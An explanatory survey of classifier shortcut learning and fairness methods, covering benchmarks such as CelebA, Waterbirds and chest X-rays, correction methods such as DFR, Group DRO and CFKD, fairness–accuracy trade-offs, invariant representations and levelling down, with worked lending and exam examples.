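The table gives the difference in accuracy between men and women on CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities. The last column shows how strongly the chosen attributes correlate with gender.

| Task | Ordinary training | Gender known | One substitute | Two substitutes | Correlations with gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
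| Necktie | 18.0 points | 8.6 | 9.2 | 8.4 | 0.19, 0.42 |
| Sideburns | 12.0 points | 6.0 | 6.2 | 6.8 | 0.79, 0.02 |
| Grey hair | 5.9 points | 3.3 | 3.4 | 3.6 | 0.11, 0.07 |

The substitutes worked nearly as well as gender itself. Majumdar and colleagues argue that a substitute helps when it correlates with gender. This fits the effect of adding a second substitute, but it does not explain why the gap for grey hair shrank by more than 40% with an attribute that had almost no correlation with gender.

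A weak baseline may explain part of the gain. On another dataset, the ordinary classifier for bangs predicted "no" for every face. On CelebA, Learning from Failure had exactly the same accuracies as ordinary training on all three tasks, as expected if both always predicted "no". The 18-point gap for neckties would then exist only because more men than women wear them, and any classifier that learned to recognise a necktie would narrow it.

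### Generative classifiers

An ordinary classifier learns the probability of a label given an image, P(y | x), and it can stop learning once the background is enough to predict the label. A generative classifier learns P(x | y), the probability of the whole image given each label, so it has to model both the bird and the background. Bayes' rule then turns these probabilities into a prediction.

A classifier can take the background into account and still correctly label a waterbird in a forest. Suppose the bird's appearance is 100 times as likely for a waterbird as for a landbird, while the forest is 19 times as likely for a landbird as for a waterbird. If the two classes are equally common and the two clues are independent within each class, the odds are 100 to 19 in favour of "waterbird", a probability of 84%. If the bird were so blurred that its appearance was only 5 times as likely for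 a waterbird, the odds would be 19 to 5 in favour of "landbird".

Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built generative classifiers from modern generative models. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. They added noise to a photograph, used the model to remove it once for each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest error, averaged over many samples of noise. For text, they put each possible label at the start of a passage and chose the one that made the passage most probable.

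Every method was tuned without group labels. The figures are worst-group accuracies, except the one for Camelyon17, which is accuracy at a hospital that supplied no training images.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Learning from Failure | Just Train Twice | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 32.2% | 28.9% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA (blond hair) | 50.5% | 34.0% | 42.1% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tumours) | 78.3% | 66.3% | 65.8% | 90.8% |
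| FMoW (satellite images) | 27.5% | 31.0% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 53.3% | 49.4% | 55.6% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier did best on all five datasets. Its lead on CelebA is less impressive than it looks, because simply balancing blond and non-blond examples gave 68.9%. On CivilComments, accuracy on ordinary test data fell from 90.6% to 79.8%, which many developers would find unacceptable.

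Li and colleagues also examined why the method works. On CivilComments, an ordinary classifier soon stopped learning from the common examples, while a generative one kept learning from both common and rare examples. Training an ordinary classifier to predict both the text and the label did not help. Worst-group accuracy was 35.4% with the extra task and 35.7% without it, compared with 61.4% for the generative version of the same network. The advantage therefore seems to come from modelling the text separately for each label.

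A generative classifier relies most on whatever predicts the label most consistently, which is not always the core feature. In a simulation where Li and colleagues made the core feature four times as variable, the generative classifier did worse than an ordinary one on both common and rare examples. The diffusion version also has to run many times for every label, which Li and colleagues say makes it too slow to be practical at present.

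### Five corrections with very little data

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) compared five ways to correct an image classifier that already relies on a shortcut. Four of the five require labels showing which images contain the easy feature, so the researchers could test what happens when a program estimates those labels. The comparison did not include Learning from Failure, Just Train Twice, BLIND or the feature sieve.

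| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR) | Retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from every group |
| Group DRO | Retrains the whole network, giving more weight to groups with a high loss |
| P-ClArC | Finds the direction in a layer that represents the easy feature, projects it out and retrains the later layers |
| RR-ClArC | Retrains the network with a penalty for being sensitive to that direction |
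| CFKD | Generates altered images that change the classifier's answer, and adds those whose true class has not changed to the training data |

CFKD needs no group labels, but an expert has to judge the true class of every altered image. In the experiments, a network trained on balanced data replaced the expert.

The researchers used five datasets. In Squares, the task is to tell whether a small square is dark or bright, and the shortcut is the brightness of the background. Smiling and Blond both use CelebA. In Smiling, the task is to detect smiles, and the shortcut is the opacity of an added watermark. In Blond, the task is to detect blond hair, and the shortcut is the person's gender. In Camelyon17, the task is to find tumours in tissue, and the shortcut is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals. In Follicles, the task is to tell whether an ovarian follicle has started to grow,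 and the shortcut is its size.

Each dataset except Follicles came in two versions of 1,000 images. In the symmetric version, the easy feature agreed with the label in 98% of each class. In the asymmetric version, the feature was split evenly in one class and 98 to 2 in the other. Each rare group therefore had eight training images and two validation images for choosing settings. Follicles had 1,507 images and a weaker natural correlation. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent when the methods had the true group labels.

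| Dataset | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | P-ClArC | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 88.3 | 53.6 | 50.3 | 37.3 | 4.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 78.0 | 81.0 | 58.8 | 63.0 | 50.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 51.2 | 32.6 | 4.8 | 27.6 | 34.1 |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0 | 84.4 | 65.4 | 42.7 | 14.3 | 1.5 |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2 | 52.1 | 55.8 | 39.4 | 38.8 | 35.8 |
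| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6 | 67.9 | 66.1 | 43.0 | 55.8 | 41.8 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 9.2 | 45.9 | 68.7 | 53.9 | 62.6 | 23.0 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 36.2 | 54.9 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 60.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| Average | 22.3 | 63.4 | 60.5 | 48.4 | 47.9 | 35.8 |

CFKD and RR-ClArC did best on average, but no method was reliable. CFKD had the highest worst-group accuracy on four of the nine datasets, but it made the classifier worse on asymmetric Camelyon17, and the researchers could not establish why. This is not an independent test of CFKD, because Bender is also its lead inventor. In addition, the network that replaced CFKD's expert had trained on balanced data that the other methods never received.

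DFR was at a particular disadvantage. The recommended practice is to retrain on images that the network has not trained on, but none could be spared. In most cases the network already classified all 32 retraining images correctly, so DFR could learn almost nothing from them. On Follicles, which had 372 retraining images, DFR did best of all.

The researchers then replaced the true group labels with guesses from SpRAy, a program that makes a heatmap of the pixels behind each prediction and groups similar heatmaps together. SpRAy worked well on Squares. For four of the nine datasets, including both versions of Blond, it produced no usable labels at all. Even where it did, a person usually had to draw the clusters by hand, and in one rare group of the Smiling images only 20% of the labels were correct. These are the worst-group accuracies with SpRAy's labels:

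| Dataset | Uncorrected | RR-ClArC | Group DRO | P-ClArC | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8 | 75.2 | 49.0 | 39.7 | 5.0 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0 | 73.8 | 56.0 | 32.2 | 45.2 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3 | 12.6 | 40.8 | 34.6 | 18.8 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 42.1 | 34.7 | 38.6 | 32.2 | 57.5 |
| Follicles | 48.1 | 45.8 | 59.3 | 66.7 | 66.7 |

On Camelyon17, three of the four methods did worse on the worst group than no correction did. Some results improved with the guessed labels. RR-ClArC's rose from 53.6% to 75.2% on symmetric Squares, even though SpRAy's labels there were nearly identical to the true ones, which suggests that luck in choosing the settings played a large part. All the experiments used one type of network and tasks with two classes, so the ranking of the methods could easily change with other networks or tasks.

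### The easy feature may be the right one

Methods that look for easy features cannot distinguish irrelevant ones from important ones. For the lender who uses income, income is both the easiest feature to learn and the only one that matters. If this lender tries Just Train Twice, the early classifier predicts that all 500 high earners will repay and all 500 low earners will default. It is wrong about 117 high earners who default and 217 low earners who repay. If the lender counts these people twice, the repayment rate in the training data becomes 62% for high earners and 61% for low earners, so income barely predicts repayment there. If the lender counts them three times, the rates are 52% and 70%, and the new classifier would rate low earners as more likely to repay.

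CelebA's labels contain known errors, so a method that gives more weight to examples the classifier gets wrong will also give more weight to mislabelled photographs.

Orgad and Belinkov base BLIND on the view that, in complex language tasks, all simple correlations are spurious. That is plausible for judging what a sentence means, which seldom depends on one word, but not for lending. A better test is whether another feature predicts the label more accurately, since a shortcut usually predicts it less well than the core feature does. Lim and colleagues measured this on several image datasets and found that shortcuts were less predictive but easier for the network to learn. In Waterbirds, the background matches the label 95% of the time and the bird always does. The lender has nothing that predicts repayment better than income, so it has no reason to suppress income. To apply this test, someone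 must know what the better feature would be. A developer can at least inspect the examples that a method singles out. If they are mostly waterbirds on land, the method has found a shortcut, but if they are ordinary people who happened to default, it has found defaults that could not have been predicted.

### Tuning usually needs some group labels

A method that trains without group labels may still need them to choose its settings. Just Train Twice has to be set to stop the early classifier at some point and to count its mistakes a certain number of times. Average accuracy is a poor guide to both settings, because relying on the shortcut raises it. The early classifier can also quickly memorise the exceptions to the shortcut. In seven of Delzer and Bender's nine datasets, the uncorrected network classified every training image correctly, so a list of its mistakes would have been empty.

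Older scores for these methods generally come from researchers who tuned them using group labels for the validation data. Fazla and Hashemi list worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds, obtained with such labels, of 75.2% for Learning from Failure and 86.0% for Just Train Twice. Li and colleagues reported 28.9% and 32.9% without the labels. They also trained every network from scratch, so tuning is not the only difference, but the older scores are a poor guide to what a developer without group labels should expect.

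One reply is that a developer needs labels only for a small validation set. How small it can be depends on the rare groups. With two images in a group, accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and Delzer and Bender found that using it to choose settings often led to the wrong ones. With 100 images, the standard error is at most 5 percentage points. But if a group makes up 1% of the data, a developer would have to label about 10,000 random images to find 100 of its members, and someone would have to know which feature to label.

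Other methods avoid group labels. Orgad and Belinkov choose the strongest correction that keeps at least 95% of the best accuracy. This limits the loss of accuracy but does not show whether the correction worked. CFKD relies on how often an expert agrees that an altered image has changed class. This is more informative but takes the expert's time. Li and colleagues used standard settings for their diffusion models, so they had little to tune.

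### Suppressing one shortcut can strengthen another

Real images contain many shortcuts, and correcting a classifier's reliance on one may only shift it to another. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and others, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, an image dataset for telling city cars from country cars. Both the background and an object beside the car usually match the label. Methods that reduced reliance on one of these shortcuts tended to increase reliance on the other.

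Suppose a classifier detects the car, the background and the object, each of which matches the label 95% of the time, independently of the others within each class. A least-squares fit gives each a weight of 0.34, so any two outweigh the third, and the classifier is still right when only the object is misleading. If the developer removes the background, the weights on the car and the object both rise to 0.50. A misleading object then cancels out the car, and accuracy on images where only the object misleads falls from 100% to 50%. This is the same omitted-variable bias that made postcode useful to the lender. A developer who checks only the background will see an improvement, because accuracy on images where both the background and the object mislead rises from 0% to 50%.

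Most experiments would not detect such a shift, because they measure one shortcut at a time. Fazla and Hashemi use photographs of cars from the Whac-A-Mole study, but their worst-group accuracy accounts for only one easy feature. Delzer and Bender also measured one shortcut per dataset, and SpRAy found others by accident. It grouped images in Camelyon17 by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and images in Blond by background colour instead of gender.

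The Whac-A-Mole study's solution is to train several last layers, each on images altered to break one shortcut, and combine the layers. This works only for shortcuts that the developer can list. CFKD could in principle correct several shortcuts at once, because it generates four different alterations of each image and adds every one that leaves the true class unchanged to the training data, whichever shortcut it involves. Delzer and Bender did not test whether it does. Generative classifiers should be less prone to the problem because they do not single out any feature to suppress, but a shortcut that predicts the label very consistently could still mislead them. With any method, the test data should include images in which each suspected shortcut misleads separately and images in which several mislead together.

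## What fairness costs in accuracy and in other fairness measures

Making a classifier fairer by one measure usually reduces its accuracy and can make it less fair by another. Part of the loss comes from the method, so a better method can avoid it. The rest comes from differences between the groups. For demographic parity, a short calculation gives the smallest possible loss of accuracy.

### The fewest errors that demographic parity allows

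Take one group of applicants, and let e be the share of them that a lender misjudges. Every loan to someone who will default raises the group's approval rate above its true repayment rate, and every refusal of someone who would repay lowers it. Therefore

approval rate − repayment rate = share wrongly approved − share wrongly refused,

and the two rates cannot differ by more than e.

The lender's two groups repay at 70% and 50%. If the lender approves the same share p of both, then

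e(A) + e(B) ≥ |0.7 − p| + |p − 0.5| ≥ 0.2.

The last step holds because the distance from 0.7 to p plus the distance from p to 0.5 is at least the distance from 0.7 to 0.5. If the lender allows some gap in approvals, the minimum falls by the size of that gap.

The calculation leaves open who bears the errors. Suppose the lender could foresee every repayment and default. With no constraint it would earn 600 units. With equal approval rates it has to make at least 100 mistakes, but it can choose where to make them:

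| Approval rate in both groups | Mistakes in A | Mistakes in B | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | None | 100 loans to people who default | 450 |
| 60% | 50 refusals of people who would repay | 50 loans to people who default | 475 |
| 50% | 100 refusals of people who would repay | None | 500 |

The lender earns most by refusing 100 creditworthy members of A, because a refusal costs it less than a default. Group size also affects the choice of approval rate. If A had 900 members and B had 100, approving 70% of each group would produce 20 mistakes, all in B, while approving 50% of each would produce 180, all in A. A developer who maximises overall accuracy would therefore choose the 70% rate, which puts the mistakes in the smaller group.

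The minimum is a poor guide to how much accuracy an ordinary classifier loses under demographic parity. The lender with two postcodes misjudges 38% of A and 50% of B, a total of 0.88. Approving everybody would satisfy demographic parity and reduce the total to 0.80, so this lender would gain accuracy, although it would lose its 75 units of profit. A classifier that relies on relevant information can lose far more than the minimum, as happened in some of the experiments below.

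### What each kind of invariance guarantees

*Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, the 2026 study that questioned whether models should encode no demographic information, connects these limits to the two kinds of invariant representation. Let Z be an applicant's representation and S the set of representations that the classifier approves. If the representation is marginally invariant, it has the same distribution in both groups, so

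P(approved | A) = P(Z in S | A) = P(Z in S | B) = P(approved | B).

This is demographic parity. If the representation is class-conditionally invariant, the same argument gives equal true positive rates when applied to repayers and equal false positive rates when applied to defaulters. Together these are equalized odds. Both proofs assume that the last layer and the cutoff do not use the applicant's group.

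The guarantees hold for any set S, so they cover every classifier built on the representation. A lender with one classifier and one cutoff needs a much weaker guarantee, and can often get it with less loss of accuracy.

When base rates differ, the two guarantees conflict. A group's approval rate is TPR × π + FPR × (1 − π), where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and π is the share who repay. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, subtracting one group's approval rate from the other's gives

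gap in approvals = (TPR − FPR) × (π(A) − π(B)).

Suppose 70% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, and the lender approves 80% of repayers and 20% of defaulters in each group. It then approves 62% of A and 50% of B, a gap of 0.6 × 0.2 = 12 points. The gap disappears only if the groups' repayment rates are equal or the lender approves defaulters as often as repayers.

The example also shows the conflict between equalized odds and calibration by group. Among approved applicants, 90% in A repay, compared with 80% in B, so one score cannot be right for both groups.

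Class-conditional invariance can also hide differences between people with the same label. Suppose most of the sick men in a dataset are severely ill and most of the sick women are mildly ill. If sick men and sick women must have the same distribution of representations, some severely ill men will get the same representation as mildly ill women. A doctor could not then tell from the representation how ill a patient is.

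Class-conditional invariance still holds when base rates change, as long as repayers and defaulters in each group otherwise stay the same. Marginal invariance does not, because it depends on the proportion of repayers and defaulters in each group. The researchers trained models on data with equal base rates and tested them on data with increasingly unequal ones. The gap in positive predictions rose from 0.02 to 0.19 with marginal invariance and from 0.01 to 0.32 with class-conditional invariance. The equalized-odds gap stayed small with class-conditional invariance, starting at 0.05 and ending at 0.03.

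### Seven tests of invariance

The researchers measured these trade-offs on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, using fair normalizing flows, a method that transforms each group's data towards a shared distribution. Each cell in the table below gives the results for ordinary training, marginal invariance and class-conditional invariance, in that order. The parity gap is the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions.

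| Task and groups | AUROC | Parity gap | Equalized-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income (Adult), by sex | 0.89, 0.79, 0.86 | 0.40, 0.04, 0.17 | 0.28, 0.40, 0.08 |
| High-level job (Dutch census), by sex | 0.90, 0.71, 0.89 | 0.30, 0.01, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.31, 0.03 |
| Violent crime in US communities, by Black share of population | 0.85, 0.67, 0.85 | 0.43, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.28, 0.28 |
| Credit default in Taiwan, by sex | 0.75, 0.68, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.08, 0.14, 0.01 |
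| Reoffending (COMPAS), by race | 0.71, 0.64, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.02, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.04 |
| Fluid in the lungs (X-ray), by sex | 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.15, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Enlarged heart (X-ray), by sex | 0.85, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.13, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.05, 0.01 |

Marginal invariance nearly closed the parity gap on every dataset. On the Dutch data the tradeoff was poor, since the equalized-odds gap rose sixfold and AUROC fell by 0.19. Calibration also worsened. On the Adult data, the marginally invariant model overestimated women's rate of high income by about 12 percentage points and underestimated men's by about 11.

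Marginal invariance did much less harm elsewhere. On COMPAS and both X-ray tasks it also narrowed the equalized-odds gap, and on the X-rays it lowered AUROC by only 0.01. The formula for the gap in approvals helps explain why. Equalized odds allows some gap in positive predictions when base rates differ, and the parity gap that remains under class-conditional invariance is a rough estimate of its size. For fluid in the lungs that estimate was 0.05, compared with a gap of 0.15 under ordinary training, so there was a large excess to remove. For the Dutch data it was 0.27, barely below the original 0.30, so nearly all of marginal invariance's reduction cut into the gap that equalized odds allows.

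Results at other settings fit this explanation. For fluid in the lungs, a moderate degree of marginal invariance lowered the parity gap to 0.07 and the equalized-odds gap to 0.02. The strongest setting lowered the parity gap to 0.01, but the equalized-odds gap rose to 0.05, probably because the correction had overshot.

It is less clear why AUROC hardly fell on the X-rays. The small gap in base rates for fluid in the lungs (31% for men and 21% for women) does not seem to explain it, because the rates of default in Taiwan differed by a similar amount and AUROC there fell by 0.07. One possible reason is that removal was less complete on the X-rays, where probes could still recover sex with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.64, compared with 0.52 to 0.58 for the attributes in the tables. Another is that sex may add little to the diagnosis, as Kim and colleagues found when they subtracted it from similar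 models.

No method removed the attribute fully, so these figures show the losses from partial invariance. The researchers had also made the base rates more unequal by deleting half the positive cases from the group with fewer of them. In the Dutch training data, this lowered the share of women with high-level jobs from 33% to 20%, compared with 62% of men. But marginal invariance did almost as badly on the unaltered Dutch data, with an AUROC of 0.71 and an equalized-odds gap of 0.27. On that data, the two groups' error rates added up to 0.70, more than twice the theoretical minimum.

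The evidence for class-conditional invariance is weaker than the table suggests. The paper also lists results for each training run, and for this method they do not match the averages. On the Dutch data, the runs have AUROCs of 0.86 or 0.87, but the reported average is 0.89. On the Adult data, the runs have equalized-odds gaps of 0.41 to 0.48, which are worse than with ordinary training, but the reported average is 0.08. The paper does not explain these differences. The figures for marginal invariance do match.

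The researchers also tried adversarial training on the X-rays. A probe could still identify sex almost perfectly (AUROC 0.95), but the equalized-odds gap for fluid in the lungs fell to 0.03. A smaller gap therefore doesn't prove that a method has removed the attribute. The researchers suspect that earlier reports of benefits from "removing" demographic information came from methods that had failed to remove it.

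A developer who only needs equal rates of positive predictions across groups can adjust the final scores without changing the representation. On the Dutch data, this achieved the same parity gap with an AUROC of 0.81 instead of 0.71, but the equalized-odds gap was still 0.26.

### Policy problems where fairness cost almost nothing

The minimum of 0.2 does not apply to equalized odds or to equal opportunity, a weaker version that requires only equal true positive rates, because a perfect classifier satisfies both. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Non-Trivial Accuracy in Presence of Fairness Constraints*, note that equal opportunity is compatible with the highest possible accuracy when the inputs fully determine the label. Real inputs seldom do, so how much accuracy is lost depends on the data.

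Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, studied the trade-off between fairness and accuracy in four cases where only a limited number of people can be helped. Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental-health support to 500 people at risk of going back to jail. San Jose wanted to inspect the apartment buildings most likely to be unsafe. El Salvador's education ministry wanted to support students likely to drop out, and the researchers selected 10,000 of them in one region. The fourth case used public data from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for schools, to find 1,000 requests likely to go unfunded.

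In each case the researchers measured accuracy by precision, the share of selected cases that really had the problem. They measured fairness by recall (the true positive rate), the share of cases with the problem that the programme would reach. They then gave each group its own cutoff, chosen to equalise recall while keeping the total number of places the same. They chose the cutoffs on data from one period and tested them on data from a later one.

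Without the adjustment, recall in Kansas was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. The adjustment made recall nearly equal for the two groups. It changed precision by less than one percentage point in all four problems.

Suppose, for example, that a programme with 500 places moves 50 of them from people in one group with a 45% chance of needing help to people in another group with a 42% chance. On average, it reaches 1.5 fewer people in need, and its precision falls by 0.3 percentage points. The loss is small because people just above and just below a high cutoff have similar chances of needing help.

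Rodolfa and colleagues expect larger losses of accuracy when a programme has places for many more people, or when need is much harder to predict from the data for one group. Their results come from historical data rather than from programmes using the adjusted lists. San Jose ran a four-month field trial, but it tested the model's predictions, not the adjusted lists. Rodolfa and colleagues did not test demographic parity, so their results do not contradict the Dutch results. To use their method, a decision-maker must know each person's group when making a decision, which can be illegal in areas such as lending.

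More recent tests give mixed results on whether fairness reduces accuracy. *A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) found that accuracy generally fell as fairness rose on four public datasets, including Adult and COMPAS. The size of the loss depended on the dataset and on how far the original model was from the fairness target. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (2026) compared five training strategies on 102 samples of US census data and reported better fairness without loss of accuracy. But it measured individual fairness, which compares similar people instead of groups, so its result provides little evidence about the group gaps discussed here.

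### When the data are unfair to one group

Developers usually measure accuracy against recorded labels, which may be biased. Suppose both of the lender's groups really repay at 70%, but the records wrongly list 100 of B's repayers as defaulters. If the lender predicted true repayment perfectly, it would approve 70% of each group, but measured against the records it would seem to make 100 mistakes, all in B. Those apparent mistakes, all caused by bad records, would give B an error rate of 20%, which is exactly the minimum that parity seems to require.

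In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan tested this idea with simulated bias. In one experiment they took the COMPAS data, treated its labels as correct, and selected cases so that the groups reoffended at the same rate. They then corrupted the labels differently by group and trained classifiers on the result. The fairer classifiers were less accurate when measured against the corrupted labels but more accurate when measured against the original ones, and this advantage grew with the amount of corruption.

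This result follows partly from the set-up, since the researchers had made the true labels independent of group. They point out that the result was not guaranteed, because a classifier that guesses at random is also fair. When they used the COMPAS data without equalising the groups, enforcing parity reduced accuracy until the labels were biased enough for it to help. According to NeurIPS's summary of the reviews, *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), the reviewers accepted the paper for its ideas but found the experiments lacking.

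Wick and colleagues also simulated training samples that included too few positive cases from the protected group. Two methods enforced parity on such a sample, but they overcorrected and became unfair to the other group on test data. Another method enforced parity on a large unlabelled sample without this shortage, and it stayed close to parity.

Dutta, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Is There a Trade-Off Between Fairness and Accuracy?*, assume that the labels are correct but that the features describe one group less well. In their example, half of each group is qualified for something and everyone takes an exam. Qualified people score 4 on average in both groups. Unqualified people score 0 on average in group A but 1 in group B, so the exam separates the qualified from the unqualified less well in B. Scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1. The table gives the error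 rates for several choices of cutoff, assuming equally large groups:

| Cutoff in A, in B | Qualified people rejected in A, in B | Unqualified people accepted in A, in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2.5 (most accurate) | 2.3%, 6.7% | 2.3%, 6.7% | 4.5% |
| 2.32, 2.32 | 4.6%, 4.6% | 1.0%, 9.3% | 4.9% |
| 2.5, 2.5 | 6.7%, 6.7% | 0.6%, 6.7% | 5.2% |
| 2, 2 | 2.3%, 2.3% | 2.3%, 15.9% | 5.7% |

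The last three rows satisfy equal opportunity, and all have more errors than the first. But if the exam had been as informative for B as for A, with unqualified members of B also scoring 0 on average, the cutoffs in the last row would have been the most accurate possible, with an overall error of 2.3%. Dutta and colleagues prove that such an "ideal" version of the data always exists when the features separate one group less well.

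Under that theorem, an ideal version of the data always exists, so its existence is not evidence that the real data are biased or that the ideal version is closer to the truth. In *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025) add that the theorem relies on an approximation of error rates, so it cannot guarantee exact fairness. For data with a single normally distributed feature, they give exact conditions under which the best classifier is fair whatever the relative weight of the two kinds of error. One condition is that the groups have equal base rates. To make the lender's data ideal in this sense, someone would therefore have to change how many people repay in the data, which makes sense only if the records are wrong.

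Dutta and colleagues also prove a more practical theorem, that collecting a new feature makes a group easier to classify if and only if the feature carries information about the label that the existing features lack. Suppose group B takes a second exam, independent of the first, on which qualified people score one point higher on average than unqualified people. B's lowest possible error rate falls from 6.7% to 5.7%, and nobody in A is worse off.

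### Levelling down

In the exam example, the most accurate way to satisfy equal opportunity is to use a cutoff of 2.32 for everyone. This rejects fewer qualified members of B, but it doubles the share of qualified members of A who are rejected, from 2.3% to 4.6%. Those extra rejections don't help B, because B's cutoff could have been changed without changing A's. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this levelling down, which means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off without helping the other group.

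Their main example is a system that screens patients for lung cancer risk and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. A hospital can lower the risk cutoff for Black patients, which finds more cancers but also leads to more unnecessary scans. At some point the extra scans become unacceptable. If a gap remains, the hospital can close it only by missing more cancers in white patients, which helps nobody.

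Software does this because developers usually ask for the most accurate classifier that satisfies the fairness criterion. Changing the predictions the classifier is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both groups have some. Changing uncertain predictions in both groups therefore reduces accuracy less than changing more confident ones in the worse-off group alone.

Mittelstadt and colleagues ran example code from two popular toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. They made Fairlearn's decision trees deeper so that the model could treat the groups differently. In both toolkits, the gap between groups closed partly because the disadvantaged group did better and partly because the advantaged group did worse. They also cite a study by Zietlow and colleagues in which most fairness methods for computer vision lowered the average true positive rate of every group. A developer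 who reports only the gap between groups would not notice these losses.

Their remedy is to set a minimum rate for every group instead of requiring equal rates. Suppose the exam may reject at most 5% of qualified people in either group. Group A keeps its cutoff of 2, and B's falls from 2.5 to about 2.36. The overall error is 4.6%, lower than with any of the equal rates in the table. The rejection rates for qualified people still differ by 2.7 points between the groups, and the exam now accepts 8.8% of B's unqualified people, up from 6.7%.

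The objection to levelling down is strongest in medicine, where missing one patient's cancer does not help another. It is weaker when people compete for a fixed number of places. The Kansas programme could reach more Black people in need only by reaching fewer white people, and Mittelstadt and colleagues exclude such cases from their criticism. Relative chances also matter more in a competition, because a job applicant can lose out when the employer assesses rivals more accurately. Mittelstadt and colleagues also consider whether equality itself could justify levelling down, but conclude that it rarely can in practice.

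### Drawing and reading a trade-off curve

Most fairness methods have a setting for the strength of the correction, so one figure for accuracy and one for fairness say little about the method. A curve over many settings is more informative. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) describes a sound way to draw one:

1. Train classifiers with many different settings, and measure each one's accuracy and fairness gap on validation data.
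2. Discard every classifier that another one beats on both measures. The rest form the Pareto frontier.
3. Measure the remaining classifiers again on test data, and plot those results.
4. Repeat with several random seeds and average the curves.

The second measurement matters because some classifiers reach the frontier by luck.

The slope of the frontier shows how much accuracy the model loses as the gap closes a little further. In Kenfack and colleagues' results for FairTFM, the model that hides whichever column the user names, raising the loss weight from 0.7 to 10 lowered accuracy by about 1.3 points for each point the gap in positive predictions narrowed. Raising it from 10 to 25 lowered accuracy by nearly 6 points for each point. Few developers would want that second increase. Logistic regression is not on the frontier, because FairTFM at the lowest weight was slightly more accurate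 and had a smaller gap.

The curve should also include a classifier that gives everyone the same answer. It has no gap, and mixing it with the ordinary classifier provides a simple baseline. A sophisticated method is not worth using if it is less accurate than this mixture at the same gap. The lender that uses income classifies 66.7% of applicants correctly, with a 60-point gap in approvals. Approving everybody is correct for 60% of applicants, with no gap. If the lender tossed a coin for each applicant to choose between these rules, it would be correct for 63.3%, with a 30-point gap.

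Summaries of a curve can hide bad settings. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) therefore uses two measures of area. One grows as a method offers better combinations of accuracy and fairness, and the other grows as it produces more poor ones. A method that scores high on both has some excellent settings and some poor ones, so a developer could still choose badly.

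An accuracy-fairness curve shows only the fairness gap plotted on its axis. On the Dutch data, a plot of accuracy against the parity gap would show marginal invariance closing that gap, but not the sixfold rise in the equalized-odds gap. A developer should draw a curve for each criterion that matters and plot each group's true and false positive rates beside it to show any levelling down.

The choice of cutoff can also affect the results. The marginally invariant model for the Adult data had an equalized-odds gap of 0.40 with the cutoff the researchers chose on validation data, but only 0.06 with a cutoff of 0.5, because it then predicted a high income for few people of either sex. The curve should use the cutoff the classifier will use in practice.

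## Checking the corrected classifier in realistic and new settings

A trade-off curve shows how a classifier performs on people from the same source as its training data. Hospitals and employers later use the classifier on other people, with different equipment or instructions, and a fairness correction that worked at first can stop working.

### 3,456 X-ray classifiers

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on five other collections from the United States, Spain and Vietnam. Each network had one of four tasks: detecting an enlarged heart, fluid around the lungs or a collapsed lung, or predicting "No Finding", meaning a healthy X-ray. For each task, the researchers considered fairness by age, race, sex, and sex and race combined. They used six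 training methods: ordinary training, two methods that gave some groups more weight, two that used an adversary to hide the attribute, and one that averaged the network's weights over the course of training. They ran each method with 12 settings and three random seeds for every task and attribute, which makes 4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 3,456 networks.

The fairness gap was the difference between two groups in how often a network missed disease. With ordinary training, the gap reached 30 percentage points between patients over 80 and patients aged 18 to 40.

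The researchers then trained probes on the networks' representations. On "No Finding", networks that encoded age more strongly had larger age gaps (R = 0.82). The other correlations they list range from 0.59 (sex, collapsed lung) to 0.81. These correlations are strong but do not prove that encoding caused the gaps, since a training method that happened to reduce both would produce the same pattern. Kim and colleagues later found no such link between models' dependence on race and their racial gaps.

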